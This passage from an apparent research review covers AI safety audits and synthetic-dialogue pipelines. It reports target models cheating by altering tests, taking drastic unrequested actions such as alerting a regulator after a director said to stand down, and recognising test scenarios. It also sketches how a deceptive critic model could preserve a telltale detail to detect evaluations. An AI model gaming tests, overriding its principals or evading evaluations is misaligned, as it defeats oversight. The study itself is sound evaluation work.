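Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, except that several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, especially with both changes in place. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for misconduct now came later, surrounded by mundane material, and some targets missed or ignored them.

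A lower score for misconduct is ambiguous, because the target may have seen an opportunity to misbehave and declined it, or it may never have opened the relevant file. Only the first is evidence of good behaviour. A judge could record whether the target noticed the opportunity and then score only the audits in which it did.

### Comparing audits with real conversations

A target can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Kissane and colleagues used another measure, the realism win rate. They had a judge compare an audit transcript with 25 or 30 real ones, one at a time, and pick the more realistic of each pair. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit.

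They used it to test a different remedy, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In 50 audits where Sonnet 4.5 was asked to fix code without changing an impossible test, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. These resources also did better than the realism approver, much as the list of facts in *MedDialogRubrics* removed more errors than the feedback loop.

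The remedy had limits. Real codebases made the judge much less likely to call an audit "too clean", but slightly more likely to flag inconsistent tool results, probably because the auditor had more to keep track of. In the shutdown scenario, the win rate stayed near zero with the resources alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well raised it only to 19.3%. Examples of real users' messages didn't help much in audits of ordinary chat. That is discouraging for synthetic dialogue, where the user's messages are most of what the generator has to get right.

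Real transcripts can score below a 50% win rate, which seems the natural target because a judge choosing between two real transcripts from the same source would pick each half the time on average. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports a win rate of 43% for ten real coding sessions against a separate set of real ones. Audits that continued those sessions from a point partway through scored 42%, compared with 29% for Petri audits written from scratch. The continued transcripts had an advantage because they opened with genuine text, which the judge also read.

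The score also depends on the judge's skill. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, picked ordinary Petri audits over real conversations 66% of the time, which reflects Haiku's limited skill as a judge more than the audits themselves.

The effect of realism on measured misconduct remains uncertain. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the tests. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors a single real codebase. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average score for similar cheating fell from 4.8 to 1.3 with one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 with another. Two other auditor-target pairs scored too low from the start to show a drop.

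They then ran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios and resources, and cheating fell in three of four pairings. With the original yes-or-no grader, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant, so the earlier study may have missed an effect because its measure was too coarse. Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase may limit the auditor's freedom to build a tempting scenario, which would weaken the audit, or that targets may cheat less when the work looks real, which would make the audit more accurate.

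### Letting the target criticise the drafts

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further than the approver with a method called critique refinement. A separate copy of the target model reads each draft and comments on how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target compares the revision with the best version so far and keeps the more realistic one. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of refinement, and the best version of each then competed in a knockout tournament.

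Unlike the approver, critique refinement puts every turn through revision, however good the first draft was, so its preferences can affect the whole conversation.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 scenarios on four targets, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Each target also judged the realism of its own audits.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Cost relative to ordinary Petri | Concerning behaviour |
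|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 21× | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 23× | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 18× | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 29× | Rose |

The win rate rose for every target but stayed well below 50%, and below the 43% that Lim and Neo measured for real sessions. Each turn took 12 drafts, 8 sets of comments and 11 comparisons, while ordinary Petri needs one draft. The costs in the table assume that the software efficiently reuses text the models have already processed. Actual spending on the two Claude targets was about twice the table's figures.

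In a separate set of coding audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the realism approver with a version of critique refinement that writes one draft and revises it four times. Critique refinement was the best single method on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but neither method lifted GPT-5.5's win rate above 1%. Critique refinement did best on all five targets when combined with DISH, an add-on that runs the target inside the real software that coding agents use.

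The comments mattered more than the number of drafts. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight drafts without comments barely changed it. Each comment could point out a specific giveaway to remove.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar budget to run the ordinary auditor for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several alternative branches. The branch with the most misconduct was worse than what critique refinement typically produced, so longer audits may be the better choice for someone who only wants to find bad behaviour. The most realistic branch had a win rate of 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same reduced set of comparisons. If they had chosen and scored the branch with the same real transcripts, the winner's curse would have inflated the 18% to 26%.

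### What the audits lost

Revising for realism made the auditor less faithful to its scenario. Its faithfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in audits of GPT-5.5 and by less for the other targets. With Sonnet 4.6, the sixteen rounds of revision lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.79, while choosing among drafts without comments left it unchanged. Models produced these scores, and nobody checked them against human ratings. Realism still improved in scenarios that the auditor carried out about as well as before, so the gains didn't come only from abandoning the test.

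To find the cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the ten scenarios most prone to this problem and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the comments. GPT-5.5 took the scenario's specific goal into account in about 9% of its comments, and Opus 4.8 in 49%. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to comment on high-stakes drafts, which protected the scenario but reduced realism somewhat. Forbidding GPT-5.5 to supply ready-made rewrites made no difference, so the problem was the content of its advice rather than the form.

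The audits also became longer, less blunt and slower to reach the point. In one scenario, the target, GPT-5.5, monitors emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it found that the company was underreporting its emissions, alerted the regulator, and later sent a second alert after a director told it to stand down. In the revised audit, the plant hadn't exceeded any limit, no false report was about to go out, and a manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. It scored lower for concerning behaviour in this scenario, but that doesn't show it had become more cautious, because the revised audit never put it in the situation that had provoked the behaviour.

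Elsewhere, the revision exposed behaviour that blunt audits had missed. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times when the system prompt openly described a drug marketplace and the user asked for MDMA. When the prompt read like an ordinary online shop's and the user complained about a previous scammer, the model searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, identifying its mistake only a turn later.

A supervisor that optimises one property of a turn tends to sacrifice others that conflict with it. The counselling supervisor in *PAIR-SAFE*, for example, made replies warmer but lost useful questions. In an audit, realism often conflicts with the temptation the audit is meant to present. Mentioning the neglected property in the prompts may not be enough. Ahlqvist and colleagues told the critic not to contradict the seed, reminded the auditor of the seed every turn and pressed both to carry it out after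 the halfway point, but the score still fell. A pipeline could instead check each draft for both realism and temptation, and discard any that seem realistic but no longer test anything.

### Whether the critic can be trusted

Critique refinement works only if the critic can recognise what looks artificial and reports it honestly. A deceptive target acting as the critic could leave one telltale detail uncriticised, or prefer drafts that contain it, so that it can still recognise when it is in a test. If the same target also judged realism, it could rate those audits as realistic, and the problem would not show up in the win rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this and expect they could detect it in current models, but they did not investigate it.

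Two checks tested whether the gains merely reflected each model's own taste. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged each other's coding audits, critique refinement still improved the win rate for both. One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness, almost all without knowing which method had produced them, and the ratings were lower with critique refinement for every target. This second check doesn't rely on a model to judge honestly, but it covers only transcripts that a model had already flagged, and only awareness that the target stated.

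## Experiments on how judging models err and how revision drifts

Measuring a supervisor's errors in dialogue requires sorting many turns into sound and flawed by hand, and few teams have done this. Researchers have tested judges much more thoroughly on code, computer tasks and single questions, where people agree more easily on what counts as a mistake. These experiments show which way judges tend to err, but the effect of the same errors on a set of conversations is mostly inference.

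### Leniency

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote the feedback, and the same 14 then judged all of it. A piece of feedback was valid if, for example, it pointed out a real bug, and invalid if it suggested a wrong fix or described code that wasn't in the program. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models.

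Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would be right 90.7% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, the first judge would reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones and 37 of the 925 valid ones. Invalid feedback would still make up 6.0% of what it approved, down from 7.5% before judging.

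Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stricter judge, had the opposite problem. It had the highest true rejection rate, 53.5%, and the lowest true approval rate, 83.8%. It would reduce the flawed share to 4.3%, but it would reject 150 sound pieces of feedback along with 40 flawed ones. In a dialogue pipeline, a supervisor like this would mostly change turns that had nothing wrong with them.

A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and more than a quarter of it got past every judge. Jain and colleagues also tested a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. This raised the true rejection rate to 30.9% and kept the true approval rate at 95.5%. With the veto, the flawed share would be 5.5%, but each turn would need 14 judge calls.

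Their other remedy corrects the estimate of quality and leaves the data alone. If a share g of the drafts is sound, a judge with true approval rate T and true rejection rate R approves a share

P = gT + (1 − g)(1 − R)

P is easy to count for every writer-judge pair. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to anchor T and R, then fitted g for writers with unlabelled feedback. The largest error in g was 1.2 percentage points with five labelled sets and 15.8 with none, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto.

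A dialogue builder could use the same method to estimate how many drafts are flawed, but not to identify which ones. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. With T at 96% and R at 25%, P moves by 0.21 points when g moves by one point, so an error of one point in P shifts the estimate of g by almost five points. The method also assumes that a judge's rates stay the same whatever it is judging.

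In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that assumption. They tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts by software agents to carry out tasks on phones, websites and desktop computers. The judges read the record of each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. Three people labelled every attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

The best judges were much less lenient than those in the programming study. Claude Opus 4.8 approved 91.1% of the successful attempts and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. But the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, which costs far less to run, approved 99.8% of the successes and rejected only 46.3% of the failures.

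How often a judge rejects bad work depends as much on the task as on the model. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, rejected 69.0% of the failed computer tasks, but no judge in the programming study rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid feedback. Sun and colleagues also assembled a harder subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. On this subset, the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o rejected fell to 17.2%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fell to 69.7%.

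In two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. Across all the judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. The strictest judge, however, approved 73.0% of the successes and rejected 92.2% of the failures, so wrong approvals of any kind made up only about 28% of its errors. These figures, from Sun and colleagues' own results table, contradict their claim that accepting incomplete tasks was every judge's leading error.

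The judges relied heavily on what the agents wrote about their own work. Removing the agents' written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Varying which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same judge did. An agent that said it had finished could therefore mislead a judge even when the screen showed it had not.

Neither study tested dialogue, but this result probably carries over to dialogues in which an assistant uses tools, because the tasks are similar. If the assistant writes "I've moved your appointment to Thursday", the supervisor has to compare that with the tool's output, much as these judges had to check the screen. A supervisor that accepts the assistant's account without checking it would leave conversations in the data where the assistant reports things it never did.

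The inference is weaker for counselling or small talk, where people disagree about what a flaw is. Supervisors tested on dialogue also vary in how readily they approve. The one built by Chu and colleagues approved only about half of sound lines, while the generic judge in the revised *PAIR-SAFE* experiment objected to fewer than one reply in 200. Criteria and instructions can evidently push a supervisor in either direction, so the rates from code or computer tasks aren't safe estimates for a dialogue supervisor.

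The finding that judges miss plausible-looking flaws probably does carry over. A lenient supervisor would remove blatant mistakes and leave subtle ones, such as a fluent reply that slightly misstates what the client said three turns earlier. Anyone who skimmed the dataset would think it was cleaner than it is.

### Surface features

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a test built from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. It is designed to separate bias from lack of knowledge. A judge that misses a factual mistake may not know the fact, whereas a biased judge gets the answer right and then changes its verdict because of something irrelevant.

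Zhou and colleagues studied 12 biases in judging models. For most of them, a model rewrote each pair of answers, adding an irrelevant feature, such as a citation, to the worse answer and weakening or removing it in the better one. Another model then discarded any pair whose ranking the rewrite seemed to have changed. For the remaining biases, the researchers swapped the order of the answers, inserted a misleading sentence, or began the better answer by stating its author's gender or race. They counted how often a judge that had ranked the original pair correctly got the altered pair wrong.

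| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Emotional tone | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 52.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 62.5% | 51.4% | 30.8% |

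Length, formatting and order were the most persistent problems. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for grading, was the least robust of the 18 judges. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two scoring models were each right on about 83% of those pairs, but irrelevant features overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

For the stronger judges, some of these flips are probably noise. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only two points. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

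Every judge in JudgeBiasBench dates from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran similar tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also sent each original prompt twice to see how often a judge changed its verdict when the prompt stayed the same. Bias is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated (CR) minus the share that stay the same after an irrelevant change (RR).

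The order of the answers has little effect on the newer judges. Swapping two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts by the older judges, beyond chance, but at most 6 by any of the newer ones. The newer judges also showed no clear bias towards an answer said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model.

The effect of length has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five of the 2026 judges often stopped preferring the better answer when it was padded. Emotional tone and invented citations affected judgments at least as much as before.

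Current judges may still favour length when the extra words have some content. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models play the doctor in simulated consultations and then rank one another's work. In eight-turn consultations, doubling the length was associated with ranking 2.7 places higher out of eight, after controlling for which model played the doctor. The longer consultations may have ranked higher simply because, unlike padded text, they contained more useful questions and advice.

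All the tests of surface features by Lukassen and colleagues, and most of those in JudgeBiasBench, compare two answers. A supervisor usually reads one draft at a time, so the order of answers matters only if it chooses among several. Length and formatting could affect its judgment in both cases. If a supervisor favors fuller turns, the dataset will probably have few people who answer "yeah, I guess", although real clients and customers often do. A supervisor that marks down padding could remove the people who ramble. Both effects are inferences, and which one occurs would depend on the model and the criteria.

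Emotional tone is a more worrying case for dialogue. The evidence comes from mathematics and science answers that a model rewrote to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. An angry tone is out of place in an explanation of decimals, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. A counselling client, however, has good reason to sound angry. If a supervisor marks down strong feeling there too, the simulated clients left in the dataset will be calmer than real ones, even though no single conversation will look wrong.

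Cheaper judges may be more susceptible to these effects. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The typical one costs about a 37th as much as a 2026 language-model judge, which makes it attractive for reviewing large numbers of turns. All eight they tested were sensitive to both order and tone. Giving the better answer an emotional tone cut the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Because these models can't write comments, a pipeline could use them to trigger resampling but not to guide a revision.

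### A judge's own text

A strong model may rank its own answers first because they are best, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was correlated with their ability to recognise their own writing. Later studies also checked which answer was really better, but a judge that can't answer a question often can't tell which answer to it is right, so it may still pick its own wrong answer by chance.

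Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control to isolate self-preference. They measured how strongly a judge favoured its own answer when that answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

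About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On one set of everyday requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% probability of being the better one, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, this bias toward a model's own answers was zero or slightly negative in models of up to 3 billion parameters but reached 11.9 points at 32 billion.

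A judge can also favour its relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four older families of open models judge one another's answers in pairs, always in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. If P(j, c) is the average share of support that a judge from family j gives to answers from family c, their measure for family f is

lift = P(f, f) − ⅓ Σ P(j, f)

where the sum covers the three other families of judges. This compares different judges on the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out.

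The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 16 points higher than its support for other families, but this gap overstates its bias because Qwen's answers were the strongest. Yi's answers were the weakest, so the same comparison would have shown no bias in the Yi judge, although its lift was also 7.6 points. The lifts ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and adding human ratings of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect.

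Judges may prefer text from their own model family because the wording is familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as other text. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since text from the same family can be similar in other ways.

Ansari and colleagues studied this question in the setting closest to synthetic dialogue. They compared the rank each model gave its own work with the average rank the other seven gave it. On 620 medical questions from practising physicians, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three places higher. In the simulated consultations, where a ninth model always played the patient, the average gap was 0.53 to 0.62 places and didn't clearly change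 as the conversations grew from two turns to eight.

The judges favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden, so hiding names doesn't remove the bias. Revealing the names reduced it slightly. Physicians haven't finished their blind review of the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether the models ranked their own answers too high or the other judges ranked them too low. A model that has learned a false claim will also tend to include it in an answer and then rank it as correct.

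*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides evidence against self-preference. Ten judges rated selections that models had made, and their apparent preference for their own selections disappeared after the analysis accounted for the selections' quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap before this adjustment, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. If familiar wording drives self-preference, judges may show less of it toward selections than toward answers written from scratch. The judges also differed widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

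The effect on a pipeline depends on whether the supervisor ranks drafts or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own medical answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale because it scored harshly in general. Terra would probably choose too many of its own drafts if it chose among drafts from several models, but it might reject more of its own than another supervisor would if it approved every draft above a fixed score.

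Many pipelines have only one generator. If the supervisor comes from the same model family, self-preference would appear as leniency towards every draft, because there is no text from other models to reject. It could also make the approved turns less varied than the drafts. If the supervisor favours text that it finds predictable, the generator's typical turns will pass more easily than its unusual ones. This is an inference from work on single answers. Pairing models from different families, as in *SALMONN-duo*, should weaken the effect.

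### Revising to satisfy a judge

A supervisor's comments can carry its biases into new text, and each further round of revision gives those biases another chance.

In the *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) experiments, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini criticised and revised their own outputs for up to ten rounds. The models increasingly overrated their work compared with an outside measure of quality, and human ratings did not measurably improve. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports a similar gap between a judge's scores and human ratings of the quality the revisions were meant to improve. It also cites an experiment in which repeatedly rewriting tweets for engagement made them worse in another respect.

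These experiments used older models, so they don't show how large the drift would be with a model from 2026. The closest hint from counselling is an impression reported in *PAIR-SAFE*, which used GPT-4o-mini, that later rounds of revision made replies more generic.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the comments themselves help. Qwen3-8B revised the same first drafts of writing tasks with different comments, and a model graded the results. The first drafts averaged 72.33 points.

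| Comments given to the writer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt at the text | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 |
| Comments from an untrained model, gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Comments from a critic trained for this writer | 2.78 |

In the first row, the writer gained almost a point by revising without comments. Specific advice from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, added only about half a point more. Developers who count how often a revision passes after a first draft fails, and credit the supervisor with the whole improvement, will overestimate how useful its comments are. Asking for a revision without comments would be a simple control.

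The critic's results came from training with a reward called TAIScore. For each first draft, the critic wrote four different comments, and the writer produced a revision for each. A judge then read the task, draft, comment and revision together and assessed whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still fitted the task. Training made comments with above-average scores more likely. Sensible comments that the writer couldn't carry out scored low, as did vague comments that happened to precede a better draft.

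Which comments worked best depended on the model using them to revise. When Kim, Khalifa and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge rated the comments more highly, but on average the writer model followed them no better and its revisions improved hardly any more. When they kept the comments and used a larger writer instead, the revisions improved considerably. They also trained critics for three different writers and used each critic's comments to create training data for Qwen3-8B. Data from the critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for data from the other two.

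People agreed that the writing had improved. In a blind comparison on 50 tasks, they preferred the writer trained with the tailored critic on 35 and the writer trained with the untrained critic on 7. Judged revision drifted away from human taste in 2024, but this result suggests that it doesn't have to. However, the test was small, covered only writing tasks, and compared the writers after they had learned from the revisions. It didn't follow the same text through ten rounds.

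A forerunner of this method was tested on dialogue. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic according to the share of revisions that a judge preferred to the original reply. For comparison, they also trained critics on which comments looked better, without checking the revisions. On dialogue, this comparison training made three of the five critics less useful than they had been before any training. With a critic based on Llama 3, for example, the share of revisions preferred to the original fell from 75.8% to 68.7%. Rewarding critics for preferred revisions raised that share to 87.0% and improved all five critics.

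GPT-4 made these comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect its biases as a judge, and people might prefer different dialogue. The finding still gives builders a reason not to trust a supervisor just because its comments read well. For example, "show more empathy and explore the client's ambivalence" sounds like expert advice, but a small generator may respond to it by adding "That sounds really hard" to every other turn.

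If dialogue revision drifts in this way, the supervisor's scores will rise from draft to draft while readers see little improvement, and the revised turns will share phrases that the first drafts lacked. Both predictions are extrapolated from results on essays, mathematics and short texts. A builder who saves every rejected draft can test them by counting the shared phrases and asking people whether they prefer the first or last version, without telling them which is which.

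## Comparisons of synthetic conversations with human ones

Homogenisation may not be visible in any single conversation, so researchers look for it by comparing whole sets of conversations, preferably with human ones as the reference. The realism win rate used in Petri audits can't detect it, because a thousand near-copies of one convincing conversation would all score well.

### How to measure variety

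The simplest measure of diversity, distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. Researchers can compute it within each conversation or across the whole set, and the two scores can differ widely. If a pipeline wrote the same varied conversation 1,000 times, the score within conversations would be high, but the score across the set would be close to zero.

Embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. A model turns each text into a vector, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) generated ten conversations for each of 500 client personas and compared the client's words. The average distance between conversations with the same persona was 0.09 when GPT-4o-mini played both speakers and 0.34 when DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the client instead. Luo and Laban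 count a small distance as a success because they wanted personas to stay consistent, but a builder who wanted ten different conversations from one persona would regard the same 0.09 as homogenisation.

For the spread of strategies, researchers label what each counsellor turn does, such as asking a question, affirming or making a suggestion. If p_s is the share of turns that use strategy s, and there are S strategies, the evenness is

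J = −Σ p_s log p_s / log S

which is 1 if all strategies are equally common and 0 if the counsellor uses only one. To compare how conversations unfold, researchers score the client's distress at each turn, stretch every conversation to the same number of points, and measure the distance between the resulting curves.

Conversations can differ in wording but follow the same course. In two invented sessions, a student dreads an exam and a man's father has moved out. The student's counsellor says "That fear makes sense" and later "Try one past paper tonight." The man's counsellor says "Anyone would feel hurt" and later "Maybe write him a letter." All 14 two-word sequences in these lines are different, so distinct-2 is 100%. But both counsellors affirm and then suggest, so the evenness of strategy use is 0.33 if eight strategies are available. If both clients' distress falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to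 0.2, the distance between their courses is zero. Adding a third session, in which the counsellor repeats the lines said to the student but the client gets angrier, would cut distinct-2 to 67%, even though only this session follows a different course.

A varied set of synthetic conversations can still be unlike human ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) used a model to describe how each user behaved, clustered the descriptions, and compared the share of real users in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated users, Q(c). The divergence Σ P(c) log[P(c)/Q(c)] is large if the simulator misses behaviours common among real users. Swapping P and Q makes it large if the simulator produces behaviours that real users rarely show.

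On coding tasks, a symmetrical version of this measure was 0.028 between two groups of real users and 0.246 between real users and the closest of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw text instead, every simulator looked close to real users, because the simulators and users discussed the same tasks in similar words.

### Ten counselling datasets

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied measures of this kind to ten counselling datasets. Only ESConv is fully natural human conversation, with 1,300 text chats between people in difficulty and trained peer supporters. AnnoMI consists of counselling demonstrations performed for training videos. PsyDial keeps the turns of real Chinese counsellors, lightly edited, but GPT-4o rewrote every client turn.

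The other seven sets are synthetic. Four came from other teams (CACTUS, PsychEval, SimPsyDial and PsyChain), and Gong and colleagues generated the remaining three, which total 2,050 conversations. They split one of these three, Baseline, by whether one model wrote the whole script or two agents took turns, so their results cover eight synthetic sets.

They also measured how closely the client's state depends on what the counsellor has just done. Let Y_t be the client's distress (low, medium or high) before the counsellor speaks, Y_{t+1} the distress afterwards, and X_t the counsellor's strategy or emotion. The conditional mutual information I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t) is the average number of bits by which knowing X_t reduces uncertainty about Y_{t+1} when Y_t is already known.

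If the prompt has the counsellor give advice late in the conversation and the client cheer up late, advice will predict relief even if neither speaker responds to the other. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues shuffled the counsellor's turns among moments with the same client state in the same fifth of the conversation, then subtracted the association that remained from the original one.

| Dataset | Counsellor turns using the two commonest strategies | Variety of distress courses | Strategy link (bits) | Emotion link (bits) |
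|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human) | 44% | 1.08 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI (performed) | 62% | 0.93 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial (model client) | 53% | 0.96 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| SimPsyDial | 67% | 1.01 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| CACTUS | 59% | 0.91 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | 94% | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| Zero-shot | 68% | 0.81 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Dual Agent | 86% | 0.73 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Baseline, one model | 62% | 0.71 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
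| PsyChain | 71% | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Baseline, two agents | 78% | 0.58 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Two strategies account for 59–94% of counsellor turns in the synthetic sets, compared with 44% in ESConv. Some of this gap comes from the choice of reference. ESConv's supporters are peers, who talk about themselves in 12% of their turns, whereas professional norms discourage this and PsyDial's counsellors do it in only 1%. Measured against PsyDial's 53%, CACTUS is not much more concentrated than real professionals, but PsychEval and Dual Agent still are. (AnnoMI's 62% is misleading because its largest category is "other", which covers 41% of turns.)

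The prompts largely determine which strategies counsellors use most. PsychEval's prompt calls for frequent Socratic questioning, and 94% of its counsellor turns are questions or suggestions. Gong and colleagues prompted their own counsellors to validate the client's feelings, and affirmation made up 44–50% of the turns.

Distress followed less varied courses in every other dataset than in ESConv. Gong and colleagues sorted these courses into five typical shapes. No shape covered more than 30% of ESConv, but 93% of the two-agent Baseline conversations had the same one, in which high distress never resolves. Baseline's strategy and emotion labels were still fairly diverse, like the wording in the invented sessions.

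SimPsyDial came closest to ESConv and was more varied than AnnoMI and PsyDial. Each of its 1,000 clients is based on a different real post from someone seeking help, which probably explains much of its variety. Better client profiles may therefore add more variety than any change to how turns are reviewed.

It is easier to match how human conversations end. About 67% of ESConv conversations ended with the client in a positive state, compared with 61% for Zero-shot and 78–88% for CACTUS, SimPsyDial and PsyChain. Synthetic clients' moods aren't always too steady, either. PsychEval's clients changed sentiment more often than real ones because they were prompted to have ups and downs, resist and change the subject.

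The emotion link was weaker than ESConv's in all eight synthetic sets. The strategy link was weaker in every set except CACTUS and PsychEval, in which one model wrote both sides from a plan. Gong and colleagues attribute the strategy links in these two sets to the use of one model for both sides, since it can choose the counsellor's move and the client's reaction together. The plan must matter too, because one model also wrote both sides of Zero-shot and half of Baseline, where the strategy link was weak.

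Even in ESConv, the strategy link is slight. The counsellor's strategy provides 0.039 bits of information about the level of distress, compared with the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely levels. The link is weaker in AnnoMI, which was performed by humans, than in SimPsyDial or Zero-shot, although AnnoMI has only 130 usable sessions and many of its clients don't start out distressed. A weak strategy link is therefore poor evidence that a conversation is synthetic. The emotion link separates the human and synthetic sets better.

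All these figures depend on labels from GPT-5.6 Luna. Two other models chose the same emotion 67–70% of the time, but Gong and colleagues report no check against human labels. They also translated the Chinese sets into English before labelling, which may have weakened some of the emotion.

*Feel the Difference?* (2025) also compared CACTUS with real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and found differences in how much emotions varied and how they developed, especially for clients. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) found that clients in human sessions start with short messages, open up as the session develops, and then say less as the counsellor sums up. Synthetic clients tend to tell most of their story at the start. PsyDial's clients do this too, even though their counsellors are real, so the model that plays the client is probably the cause.

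### What better prompts repaired

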